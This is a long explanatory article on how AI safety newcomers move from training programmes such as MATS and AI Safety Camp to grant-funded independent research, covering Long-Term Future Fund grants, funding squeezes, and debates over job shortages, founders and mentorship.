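# From MATS and AI Safety Camp to grant-funded independent research: the debate over the route

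## How the programmes led to research grants

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The field is young and has few employers. Since about 2021, many newcomers have entered it through short training programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp. A good number of them did not then take a job but continued their research alone or in small groups, living on grants of a few months at a time, often from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a small philanthropic fund. Critics argue that the programmes train more researchers than organisations can hire, and that grants for independent work hide the shortage of jobs. Defenders answer that the grants let people finish work they had started, prove their ability, and sometimes found organisations that later hire other researchers.

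### Two programmes and a fund

MATS began in late 2021 as SERI MATS, named after its first home, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. It pairs each participant (a "scholar" in the early years, a "fellow" now) with an established researcher for a full-time project, usually in Berkeley. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the LTFF's public account of its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, described the mid-2022 programme as eight weeks long with seven mentors. MATS supported 63 scholars in winter 2023–24, and its *Summer 2025* reported 98 fellows and 57 mentors for that summer. For summer 2026 it announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and offered each fellow $15,000 for twelve weeks, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and meals. MATS then added its first autumn cohort as it moved to three fellowships a year (MATS, 2026).

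AI Safety Camp costs much less than MATS. It runs mostly online and part-time, over about three months. A research lead brings a project, and a team of newcomers works on it with the lead. For its eleventh edition in 2025, the camp asked donors for $40,000 to host 25 projects, or $70,000 to host 35. Stipends of $1,000 per team member and $1,500 per lead, for more than 150 people, would have raised the total to $300,000. By comparison, MATS now pays a single fellow $15,000. The organisers of AI Safety Camp wrote that they could not continue without private donors, so even the cheaper programme was hard to fund.

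The LTFF was a donor-supported fund within EA Funds, a grantmaking project of the effective altruism movement. Anyone could apply at any time, and most of the people who judged applications did so part-time, alongside jobs in research, policy or running organisations. According to EA Funds, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and its closure in 2026. Roughly half of that money went out between January 2022 and March 2024.

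### What "independent research" covers

In this debate, independent research means research people do without an employer, living on a grant or savings. The term covers some very different working lives.

An extension scholar has finished the main MATS programme and stays on for some months to complete their project. Their mentor is still involved, though less often, and a research manager checks on progress. Many extension scholars also have a desk in an office shared with people doing similar work, which in 2024 was usually the London Initiative for Safe AI.

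A team funded by a grant may have no supervisor. In March 2023 the LTFF awarded $167,480 for six months to Kaarel Hänni, Kay Kozaronek, Walter Laurito and Georgios Kaklamanos, who had met in MATS and wanted to keep looking for signs of dishonesty inside language models. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, found their ideas reasonable though not amazing and noted that none of the four had an established research record. Bergal and colleagues reported that strong references, including one from the MATS mentor John Wentworth, did much to persuade him.

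Other grantees work alone. The LTFF's next report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, lists a $71,695 stipend for Nicky Pochinkov to spend twelve months on independent research and publish the results on the forum LessWrong. A year earlier, Pochinkov had received $50,000 from the same fund as a MATS scholar continuing his work, so one person can be in more than one of these situations over time. Still, the complaint that independent researchers lack supervision applies far more to someone working alone for a year than to an extension scholar with a weekly meeting.

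Upskilling grants pay a person to learn the field's skills without requiring a research result at the end, but in practice many grants funded both study and research. After MATS, for instance, Keith Wynroe received $22,395 for five months of further study in interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network), along with time for his open projects.

When the fund's managers considered a grant for a master's student at Stanford, they compared him with the marginal MATS graduate. They judged that a degree was less of a personal strain than independent research, because universities offer more social support, but that the student might get less relevant mentorship than a MATS extension scholar would.

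### From an unfinished project to a stipend

The route to grants starts with MATS's main programme, which at ten weeks is not long enough. Scholars told MATS in 2024 that by the end of it they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. A company might keep on an intern in that position, but MATS scholars had no company to stay with. Caleb Parikh, one of the LTFF's managers, saw it as a drawback that the programme offered fewer natural routes into a managed position than an internship does. He observed that many fellows had instead gone on to LTFF grants or stayed with the same mentor.

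Under MATS's older rules, set out in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, scholars who wanted an extension had to secure funding midway through the main programme to cover housing, daily expenses and office space. MATS ran workshops on writing funding applications. During the extension, scholars answered to their outside funders for the progress of their research.

Successful applicants received a stipend, typically for three to twelve months. Oliver Habryka, another LTFF manager, described his rule of thumb as industry pay minus 30%, with 20 to 40% added for the self-employed, who must cover their own health insurance and payroll taxes. In 2023 he already doubted whether the fund could afford to keep paying that much.

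When a stipend ran out, the researcher could apply for another. Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, and his team's work on sparse autoencoders, a way of finding interpretable directions in a language model, became one of the fund's showpieces. Others found a job, began a PhD or left the field. A few founded organisations. Jessica Rumbelow's research during MATS was the main reason the LTFF gave $195,000 to start Leap Labs, an interpretability organisation.

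In early 2023 the fund gave $50,000 to Joseph Bloom, who had come through a different training course, ARENA. He had asked for six months of funding to study how a small game-playing network makes its decisions. Larsen encouraged him to apply to AI safety organisations as well, since he thought work inside one was generally more productive than independent research. But those jobs were competitive, and Larsen expected that no organisation would hire Bloom. In that case, he thought paying Bloom to do alignment research independently was a great use of the money. He also found the research promising, but he openly treated the grant as second-best to a job, which is close to what critics say about such grants in general.

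### The spring 2024 extension

The best-documented MATS extension ran from 1 April to 25 July 2024. To get in, scholars needed an endorsement from their mentor, a strong research plan, and independent funding, "generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy". (Open Philanthropy, a far larger funder than the LTFF, now calls itself Coefficient Giving.) Selected alumni and outside contractors evaluated the research plans. MATS admitted 36 of the 50 applicants. About 16 worked from London, about as many worked remotely, and a handful worked from an office in Berkeley.

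The funding rule gave outside funders a good deal of power. A scholar could have the support of both a mentor and MATS and still have no money to live on. But the rule also meant that someone with no stake in the programme had reviewed each funded project and judged it worth paying for.

The LTFF's grant list for March and April 2024 includes six stipends explicitly for MATS extension work. Abhay Sheshadri received $15,075 for four months to study the misuse of language models and ways of removing dangerous knowledge from them. Aidan Ewart received $23,159 for four months to work on a training method meant to make models safer. Danielle Ensign received $60,000 for six months to reverse-engineer Mamba, an alternative to the usual design of language models. Per month, Ensign's grant was more than two and a half times Sheshadri's. Applicants requested their own amounts and lived in different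 places, so the gap does not necessarily reflect how the fund rated them, but living on a grant clearly did not mean the same standard of living for everyone.

### The same few funders

The LTFF funded both MATS and the research that participants did afterwards. In June 2022 it gave $316,000 to run SERI MATS. By that October it had awarded Pochinkov his $50,000, Jeremy Gillen $40,000 to pursue research he had begun in the programme, and David Udell $100,000 for a year of alignment work after it. It also gave Viktoria Malyasova $4,400 in July 2022 to study a branch of alignment theory before her MATS cohort started.

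The fund did the same for AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme, on a smaller scale. In December 2022 it gave $72,500 for participants' stipends, and it backed several projects that came out of the camp. The largest was a study of why neural networks develop separate modules. The fund gave its three researchers, Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin, $125,000 in May 2022. It gave Bushnaq another $72,560 in January 2023 for two people to continue work on the subject, and gave him and Griffin about $32,000 each that May.

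AI Safety Camp counts $1.4 million in grants to projects that started there. About half the money on its list came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another philanthropic fund concerned with catastrophic risk. The LTFF gave only about $179,000 but funded six of the eleven projects, more than any other funder. Open Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund put $200,000 each into a single project on AI policy. These four funders gave well over 90% of the total.

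With so few funders, one fund's bad year reached a large part of the route at once.

### The money tightens

After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, ending a major source of effective altruist funding, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised its funding bar, the minimum expected value a proposal needs to be funded. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022. Meanwhile, applications had risen from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund held just under $1 million, about one month's spending, and had put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that still cleared the bar.

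In the EA Forum comments on the Long-Term Future Fund report, one person who had applied in late April wrote that they had received no reply after four months and two emails, and a fund manager apologised. Four months was the length of the whole 2024 MATS extension, a long wait for someone between stipends.

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF accepted 50.0% of applications, excluding those it rejected without a full evaluation. Zhang and colleagues put the same rate at 23.7% for May 2023 to March 2024. Counting every application, the rate fell from 37.4% to 19.3%. Payments dropped from about $760,000 a month to about $490,000, while the average grant stayed near $38,000. A one-third fall in spending cannot by itself halve the acceptance rate, so heavier competition must also have contributed.

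The squeeze was worst around September 2023. Donations then let the fund lower its bar to about the level of early 2023, but it became stricter about interpretability, which mattered to MATS graduates, on the grounds that other funders and employers had taken the subject up. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* later presented fictionalised versions of recent cases that had only just passed or failed, including a six-month stipend to continue independent safety research.

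### Who pays in 2026

MATS has since begun paying the extension stipend itself, apparently starting between two of its calls for applicants. In September 2024, it still offered a four-month extension that depended largely on a mentor's endorsement and "securing external funding" (MATS, 2024). In March 2025, it offered six to twelve months, named the endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan as the main criteria, and no longer mentioned external funding (MATS, 2025). The call for summer 2026 describes the extension as "fully-funded". An exact date is harder to give because the programme's FAQ still listed the old requirement alongside dates for winter 2026, most likely by oversight.

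Institutional funders had been paying for MATS extensions for some time. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)* records $245,000 for a London extension of the third cohort, when individual scholars also had LTFF stipends for their extensions. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) records a further $709,567, awarded in October 2024, for up to ten mentors and scholars to continue their research. In a later appeal for money to expand MATS in 2026, its co-director Ryan Kidd described the programme as well funded by Coefficient Giving.

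More MATS researchers now stay on after the main programme. In spring 2024, 36 scholars from a cohort of 63 did so; in 2025, MATS reported that 75 of its 98 summer researchers were continuing. MATS has accepted about 80% of those who applied to stay on from recent cohorts, up from 72% in 2024. A fellow can therefore spend a year or more in the programme before having to look for a job or outside grant.

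The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) stepped down and closed it in 2026, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that it no longer takes applications or donations. In the fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the managers explained that other grantmakers now run large programmes in the same area and that they had other work they thought more valuable. Another problem was that some awards, including grants to individuals, caused legal complications for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund, and took up a disproportionate amount of time.

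About $2.8 million of the remaining balance was to go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders choose projects together. Its first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The other $0.9 million was seed funding for the Transformative AI Fund, a successor within EA Funds. The new fund expects most of its grants to be under $150,000 and accepts applications from individuals, though EA Funds thinks the field most lacks new organisations.

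## Whether more researchers were trained than organisations could hire

MATS graduates would have needed fewer grants if more of them had found jobs. Nobody has measured the shortage of jobs, and the best-known figure is a guess by Marius Hobbhahn. In September 2023, when the LTFF was short of money, he wrote in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that the field had between 2 and 20 times as many capable people as places for them.

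Hobbhahn had just founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour such as deception, and he warned readers that this biased him. It also gave him an unusually good view of hiring, because he had applied for AI safety jobs himself in 2022, as *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023) recounts, and was reading other people's applications a year later.

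### Two to twenty times

The range is wide because Hobbhahn used two standards for who counts as usable. The factor of 2 covers people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting a job, and the factor of 20 covers everyone who could do so within half a year, given decent mentorship.

He admitted that he had no solid method. His impressions came partly from Apollo's first hiring round, whose applicants he thought could have staffed a handful of new organisations. He also knew of people whom Anthropic, DeepMind, Redwood Research and MATS had turned down, but who he thought clearly deserved a place somewhere. Some MATS graduates he knew of were struggling to find full-time work. As a benchmark, he wanted employers to hire at least half of all MATS scholars straight after the programme, and he thought the field was nowhere near that.

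Hobbhahn probably counted some people more than once. Someone rejected by MATS, Redwood and Anthropic in the same year would appear in all three sets of rejected applications, and he did not explain how he allowed for that. A bigger problem with the upper figure is that it assumes decent mentorship. If the field lacks mentors, most of the people in that figure could not have contributed in 2023. The lower figure doesn't depend on mentors, and even a factor of 2 means that for every person with a place, there is another who is ready to work but has none.

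Hobbhahn favoured new organisations over expanding old ones because he thought the field needed to grow quickly. He estimated that it had 100 to 500 full-time people and compared it with the Manhattan Project (130,000) and the Apollo programme (400,000), which suggested growth of about a thousandfold. Because he thought transformative AI might arrive in 2033 or earlier, he wanted the field to grow tenfold every two years, and he doubted that a handful of existing employers could manage it. He rightly labelled this part speculative. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers built and ran factories, so its headcount is a poor guide to how many researchers a hard problem needs.

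In a comment on the EA Forum copy of the post, Ben West objected that most people able to found an organisation could also manage a team inside an existing one, and would probably do more good there. Large companies also tend to add more jobs than small ones in absolute terms. Hobbhahn replied that existing organisations hired too slowly for anyone to build a team inside them as fast as a founder could, and that someone with an unusual research agenda might not fit into any of them. Another commenter, who had asked around at several organisations, had come to think that growth was harder than it looked from outside, because a big organisation is harder to coordinate and slower to change direction.

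One reader who replied to Hobbhahn was an experienced data scientist who had led a team in industry, then spent a year and a half on independent alignment research with help from a small LTFF grant. Many organisations had rejected this person, who was by then "sick of trying to work entirely on my own with no colleagues". In a later edit, the commenter reported that the post had led to a good position. The case supports Hobbhahn in that a capable person was going unused. But a suitable place also existed, so the problem here was matching the person to it rather than a shortage of places.

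Another reader asked why some advertised salaries were so high if the talent pool was so large. High pay makes more sense if employers were competing for a much smaller group than the one Hobbhahn counted.

### Not enough people to lead them

On this view, the field is short of people who can choose a research direction and notice when a junior colleague's project is going nowhere. Each of them can supervise only a few others. A new organisation must either hire them away from somewhere else or do without, and a group of juniors working without one may spend a year on an idea that a more experienced researcher would have dropped in a week. The number of good applications is therefore poor evidence of how many people the field can absorb.

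Hobbhahn agreed that mentorship was a huge bottleneck. But he replied that every senior researcher was once a junior one, and that people learn to lead research by leading it. He knew plenty of people who had never led research but whom he would trust with an agenda for three to ten people. They would make mistakes early on and grow into the job. A new group could spend its first year replicating published work or taking on projects that other organisations wanted to hand off. Many of the best potential mentors worked at large AI companies with good pay, good colleagues and plenty of computing power, and had little reason to take on newcomers. He also thought a failed group would be a small loss, because its members would otherwise have contributed little or nothing.

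This is a good answer over five years, but weaker over one. Replication teaches skills, but someone still has to judge the quality of the work. The claim that failure uses few resources also leaves out the time of the people who must assess, fund and advise each new group, and those people were scarce in 2023 too.

Later figures from MATS show that plenty of people are willing to mentor, which complicates the idea of a simple mentor shortage. MATS co-director Ryan Kidd reported in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications to mentor were growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications from would-be fellows. He added in the comments that MATS had accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. MATS relies largely on a committee of experts to judge whether enough of the applicants are good at mentoring.

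### What a rejection costs

Many professions reject most applicants and still do well. If a few researchers produce most of the valuable work, an employer that finds them loses little by rejecting everyone else, and those it rejects can have good careers elsewhere. On this view, the many disappointed MATS graduates are a sign that the field has become attractive.

Vaidehi Agarwalla made a version of this argument in reply to Thomas Kwa, another commenter, who saw signs of a funding shortage. Kwa had written that fewer than half of that round's MATS scholars had received money for independent research, and that two safety organisations, CAIS and FAR, had stopped or nearly stopped hiring for lack of funds. Agarwalla answered that independent research is very hard for junior people to do well, so it was not necessarily bad that some scholars went unfunded, and that an organisation's inability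 to hire proves a shortage of funds only if its work is worth paying for. Kwa later added that he was no longer certain there was a funding bottleneck.

Hobbhahn replied to the argument from concentrated talent that "powerlaws stay powerlaws when you zoom out". If a small fraction of 500 researchers does most of the important work, the same will be true of 10,000 or a million, so the argument would justify any cutoff. His logic seems right to me, but it doesn't show where the cutoff should be either.

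 That depends on whether the next hire is worth the salary and the supervision, and above all on how well employers can pick.

Rejecting most applicants does little harm if programmes can recognise the outstanding few in advance, but otherwise they will reject some of those few too. Weronika Zurek, who reviewed the published evidence in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), noted that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and that reviewers facing thousands of applications have very little time for each. This supports Hobbhahn's argument. But Zurek also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. Programmes that leave places empty while rejecting most applicants evidently rate the applicant pool lower than he did.

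### The funders answer

Hobbhahn wanted funders to offer a "starter package" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person so that groups of up to five could do research for about a year. He cited Kaarel Hänni's work as one example of promising research. Hänni's LTFF-funded team, by then called Cadenza Labs, replied that it was looking for more money.

Ajeya Cotra, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, responded that AI safety was a top priority and that she hoped to spend more on it. But she was the only person there who worked mainly on technical research grants, and she had held off on open calls for proposals because she could not have kept up with the applications. In her experience, seed grants to younger and less experienced founders often led to complications that academic and career grants did not, so Open Philanthropy had "a different and higher bar" for funding someone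 to start an organisation than for funding the same person's career development.

Linch Zhang of the LTFF, giving his own view, thought that even if the fund roughly doubled its fundraising, it would probably support its existing grantees and more independent researchers, including some below its current funding bar, before funding most new organisations.

Suppose five MATS graduates share a research idea. If they apply separately, each asks for a stipend, and the LTFF's average grant at the time was about $38,000. If they apply together on Hobbhahn's terms, they need at least $500,000, about what the LTFF paid out in a month. They would probably have to go to Open Philanthropy, where one overstretched person would hold them to a higher standard than if they had asked for career grants, so it is sensible to take the stipends. Funders' caution about organisations is therefore enough to produce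 a field of independent researchers, even if no funder prefers one. Since a stipend creates no job for anyone else, the next cohort faces the same shortage of jobs, which is one of the reasons Hobbhahn called independent research a band-aid.

Despite this preference, the LTFF had paid to start Leap Labs, and Cotra wrote that she would be excited to fund some new organisations.

### Graduates as employers

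MATS had given its own answer four months before Hobbhahn's post, in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023). Kidd accepted there that training more researchers than there were jobs was a real and important concern, but he wrote that some graduates were creating jobs. Three had started teams that hired other people: Apollo Research, Leap Labs and a group within the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field. He expected growing interest in AI to bring in more employers and funders. He also counted graduates who returned to academia or industry as successes if they did more alignment-relevant work there or gained skills that might get them hired later, a test that few graduates could fail.

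The claim about founders is easier to check. By 2026, MATS counted more than 30 initiatives founded by its 527 alumni, a strong record for a training programme. The number of people the field trains has grown much faster, though. Zurek expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026 alone, and guessed that founders start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year, not all of which survive. If 30 new organisations each hired ten people, they would create 300 jobs. Some fellows already have jobs or degrees to return to, some complete more than one fellowship, and AI companies and governments hire too. But even if only 1,000 fellows were looking for work, the new organisations would hire fewer than a third of them.

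Kidd's 2025 figures support the same conclusion. Applications from prospective fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers grew only 1.25-fold. At those rates, the number of applications per working researcher doubles about every two years. Kidd, who acknowledged a conflict of interest as a founder, concluded that the field undervalues founders and gives researchers more status, better pay and easier access to the offices where funders spend time. A person who could build an organisation therefore has good reason to write papers instead. He wanted funders to invite proposals for new organisations explicitly, and career advisers to present founding as a normal path.

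Oliver Habryka disagreed with most of this in the comments. He wrote that Anthropic, DeepMind and FAR could already absorb a great many safety researchers if the only aim were to employ more of them, though he thought the results would often be bad. He doubted that the new organisations would do anything useful. Unlike a company, which runs out of customers if its product is useless, a safety nonprofit can carry on for as long as its funders like it. Its founders therefore need a good understanding of the problem, and Habryka wanted them to demonstrate it in public writing first. Otherwise he expected young founders to end up selling training environments to AI companies. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety.

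Kidd and Habryka also disagreed about the quality of MATS participants. Kidd pointed out that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, and that measures of technical ability had risen. Habryka thought the median participant had got worse and was less interested in why AI might be dangerous. The lower acceptance rate doesn't show that participants improved, because the rate also falls when more unsuitable people apply. Part of the disagreement was about what MATS should select for. Kidd was pleased that fellows now spent more time on experiments and less on strategy documents.

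Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and MATS mentor, also raised the problem of founders' inexperience. Founders constantly have to make hard judgements, usually with no mentor to defer to and little clear feedback, and Nanda struggled to think of a successful safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder. When somebody asked about Apollo, its chief operating officer was named in reply, but another commenter objected that he seemed to have had no background in AI safety. Apollo may therefore be a counterexample that favours Hobbhahn. Kidd offered Nanda himself as another, since he had published relatively little and had hardly mentored anyone when MATS first approached him. Both examples show that backing an inexperienced person can work, but not how often it does, and Zurek found no solid data on whether the field has too few founders.

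MATS has acted on Kidd's view anyway, opening a track for founders and field-builders for autumn 2026. In *Founding and Field-Building*, it explained that money was becoming available faster than organisations could use it, the opposite of what Kwa had complained about in 2023.

### Who gets hired now

More money has not made it much easier to get a first job. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical AI safety. Many told him they lacked senior people to supervise juniors, even when they had the funds to hire. Because they could not spare the time to train anyone, they looked for people who could work almost alone from the start. Some larger organisations could have supervised more staff, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

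AI has made this worse for juniors. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code written by AI agents, while junior ones often accept it and someone else has to rewrite it. Teichman's interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. They still mostly wanted Iterators, who run experiments within an existing research agenda, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors, who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years. The training pipeline, however, has become good at producing Iterators. Teichman presented his findings as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and MATS has a stake in the subject.

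*AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026), a small count of vacancies, fits what he heard. It covers 69 open roles at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6%, about four jobs, were clearly open to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Most of the other titles didn't indicate seniority, so some of those jobs may also have been open to juniors. But organisations fill many posts without advertising them, which helps people who already have contacts.

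Applicants are plentiful. MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 for its summer programme, or roughly 18 for each of its 120 places. The interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) include an organisation that received 670 applications for one special projects role, and a hiring manager who regularly saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some employers said they would rather leave one empty than hire the wrong person. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of these interviewees were experienced professionals trying to enter the field, and many had come forward after an earlier article on the subject, so they may have had more trouble than most. Still, their difficulties suggest that employers want experienced people whom they already have reason to trust, and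 that seniority alone is not enough.

Teichman also found that the strongest signal in hiring was having worked directly with the candidate, or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had. Publications and interviews counted for less, and ordinary academic references for very little. This helps explain why a fellowship inside an employer can come close to Hobbhahn's benchmark. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, more than 40% of the first cohort joined Anthropic full-time. MATS has no such jobs to offer, but besides its extension it has launched a Residency that supports researchers for 6 to 24 months. Some employers told Teichman that even three months of close contact is often too short to distinguish a researcher who is truly independent from one who does well only under supervision. A year of work on a stipend could in principle show the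 difference, but only if someone employers trust observed the work closely.

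## Whether independent research leads to a lasting research career

Marius Hobbhahn's impression was that most people who do independent research want it to lead to a job. He had done such research alongside his PhD for about a year, and wrote *Some advice on independent research* before he founded Apollo. He and others worried about what happens to people who never get one. A smaller group, of whom John Wentworth is the best known, never wanted a job of this kind.

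### Time to finish a piece of work

A stipend pays for the months it takes to turn a MATS project into a paper. Adam Gleave, then a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, gave another reason for such grants in the fund's December 2020 question session. Employers avoid risky hires, and he thought they were right to, because firing people damages morale and a probation period takes up a supervisor's time. A fund that pays someone for six months has neither problem. Gleave was happy to offer "bridge" funding to people who fell just short of the hiring bar but would probably meet it within a few years.

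The usual example is the research on sparse autoencoders that the fund supported. A single neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, which makes the model hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to reconstruct the model's internal activity from a large set of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features each match one recognisable idea. The fund supported both Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of their team's 2023 paper. Zhang and colleagues ranked research on sparse autoencoders, by independent researchers and by Anthropic, among that year's most meaningful advances in AI safety. They believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers to continue it.

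Cunningham's prospects had looked much worse at the start of that year. In a comment on *AGI safety field building projects I'd like to see*, a LessWrong list of ideas, a user named Hoagy (almost certainly Cunningham) wrote that he had spent nine months learning the field's skills and a few more on independent research. He had come close to getting a job at DeepMind or Conjecture, both in London, and asked whether anyone nearby wanted to work in the same room and trade feedback. He then stayed in the field long enough to publish, which defenders of the route say is the purpose of grants.

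A senior figure in technical AI safety read a draft of the fund's account and strongly contested it. The critic argued that Anthropic and the independent team had published at around the same time, but that only Anthropic's paper gave enough evidence to make the method worth extending. Zhang found this plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted to lacking the expertise to settle it. If the critic was right, the field would have had sparse autoencoders in 2023 with or without the LTFF's money, and the grants were worth less as research funding. The claim about careers still holds, because a company working on a method has obvious reasons to hire people who have already made it work elsewhere.

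Lucius Bushnaq took a longer route, starting at AI Safety Camp with the part-time project on modules in neural networks, which LTFF grants then let him and his collaborators continue. He went on to Apollo Research, which pays salaries, and has said that its interpretability agenda has some relationship to ideas he developed at the camp. Six of the camp's alumni have worked at Apollo, including two co-founders, so Bushnaq may have had contacts there as well as results to show.

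Neither case shows how likely the route is to work, since people tell these stories because they ended well. No one knows what would have happened without the money, either. Cunningham had nearly found a job before the paper came out, and might have got the next one he applied for. The LTFF also expected many of its grants to fail. Gleave described its approach as hits-based, meaning it would back projects that would probably not work out for the sake of the few that did. A fund can do very well that way even if most of the people it pays do not, so a success that justifies the fund's spending is a poor reason for any one person to quit a job.

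### When no job follows

One of Hobbhahn's complaints in *There should be more AI safety orgs* was that almost nobody with a family or an established career would accept the risk of independent research. He knew of people at technology companies with solid machine learning backgrounds who would have left for a job at a safety organisation but not for a grant. In his experience women disliked independent research more than men did, which made the field's gender balance even worse, though he stressed that this was anecdotal. If he was right, a field that relies on grants loses many of the experienced people who could have supervised everyone else.

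In his earlier advice, Hobbhahn said independent research seemed paradoxical, because organisations want to hire anyone who can set a research agenda, carry it out and correct their own mistakes, and people who can't yet do this are unlikely to produce good research alone. He thought there were plenty of exceptions, such as students with a side project, people whose agenda no organisation shares, and capable people in a year with too few jobs. But he expected the typical grant to end in mild disappointment. The researcher makes some early progress, hits a problem, narrows the project, finds that even the narrower version is too ambitious, and publishes something unfinished as the money runs out. Readers are kind about it, but the researcher is dissatisfied and moves on to other things.

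He advised researchers to arrange for themselves what an employer would otherwise arrange. They should write a two- or three-page plan, ask someone more senior whether it is worthwhile, look for collaborators, and commit to publishing a result even if it is negative. He also thought joining a programme like MATS was almost always better than working alone.

Jérémy Scheurer, who had worked at the safety nonprofit FAR AI for a year and a half, was more pessimistic. In the same LessWrong discussion as Hoagy, he called independent research the default for anyone who wanted to stay in the field but had no full-time job. He was sceptical that most juniors could do it well without supervision, and especially that they would become great senior researchers without working beside people who already were. He thought the field lacked senior people most, because they start organisations and hire. If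 he is right, leaving juniors to work alone prolongs the job shortage that led them to do so.

Scheurer also argued that someone who finishes a very mediocre PhD still has the title, while someone who spends two years on independent research without producing good papers or code has only the two years to put on a CV. Nathan Helm-Burger, who felt he had sacrificed income and career capital to work on alignment full-time, replied that he would be far more effective in a group, if only because colleagues could share the routine coding and point out his mistakes.

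Another commenter answered that Einstein had his miracle year in just such conditions. Where a field has no settled methods, people can more easily do good work alone, and a few great successes may make up for many failures. Scheurer accepted that there were exceptions like Einstein. (Einstein also had a patent clerk's salary in 1905, which is the kind of security that grantees lack.)

Akash Wasil, who had written a similar list of ideas for the field, thought independent alignment researchers were better off than independent researchers in most other subjects. He noted that many PhD programmes accept fewer than 10% of applicants, and that many expect students to win outside grants or spend long hours as teaching assistants. He guessed that the best junior researchers would be ready to lead a team after a year or two of independent research. He also feared that without grants, more people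 would join the large AI companies even when that was not their best option, because the companies would have more and more money and prestige to offer.

The comparison with PhDs makes the grants look better than they were. A PhD student usually has several years of funding, while most stipends lasted three to twelve months. To live on six-month grants for five years, a researcher would have to win ten in a row. Even with a 90% chance at each renewal, fewer than 40% of researchers would get that far. Gleave had also said that the LTFF tended to set a higher bar for renewals than for first grants. It would take a chance on an unproven person once, but it wanted strong progress before paying again. Another researcher in the discussion, a year into the field, wrote that stable funding mattered "by far above all else".

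### Setting one's own agenda

Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, described independent research as an awesome job. At 29, he expected to earn about $90,000 that year, and he chose his own problems. Applying for a grant took him about a day, and he heard back in about a month. He had left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant roughly a year later.

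Wentworth thought alignment researchers still lacked the right way to frame their questions, let alone the answers. People who join an organisation tend to adopt its view of the problem. Independent researchers can decide for themselves which problems matter and bring in knowledge that others in the field lack, as he had done with systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. He advised newcomers to start by asking what the field's most important problems were and how they were going to solve them. He guessed that a large majority of people with clear answers to both questions got funding.

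According to Wentworth's summary of Oliver Habryka's view, applicants usually needed either a reference from someone the fund's managers trusted or a real grasp of the problem, shown in the application or in public writing. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on public writing. His advice was for people with roughly graduate-level technical knowledge. He excluded those who work under a mentor, whom he considered self-employed but not independent. That rules out most MATS scholars on an extension.

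Some commenters worried about readers who like the idea of being an independent researcher more than the work. One, who had once been such a person, warned that such readers might not have enough savings to take the risk, or might give up too much of a career. Another pointed out that independent researchers must rely every day on their own judgement of what is valuable, and suggested that anyone who skims a range of research agendas and finds that they all look the same is probably not cut out for the work. A 50-year-old independent researcher told newcomers not to tie their self-worth to how LessWrong users received their ideas.

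Steven Byrnes described a safer way to enter the field. He took up alignment as a hobby in 2019, kept his job, and blogged about his ideas for about a year before applying to the LTFF. The fund turned him down, but his application circulated among other funders, and one offered him a grant a few months later, so he never had a gap in employment.

Wentworth was also writing when money was plentiful. In the comments he recalled a conversation with Evan Hubinger, who evaluated applications for the LTFF. The two had very different views of what mattered in alignment but expected to mostly agree on which applications deserved funding, because there was enough money to back any project that made sense on some plausible view. A fund that has to turn down good proposals can no longer back every such project.

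By 2024, funders had become choosier about ideas. That winter and spring, yams, Jones and colleagues at MATS interviewed 31 senior figures in AI safety. Funders of independent researchers told them that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals within a few promising directions, such as the agendas of MATS mentors, rather than many speculative new ones. The interviewers inferred that these funders preferred Iterators to Connectors. Small organisations also had little use for more Connectors, because most exist to pursue one founder's ideas, and one interviewee complained of "idea guys" whose ideas were not very good.

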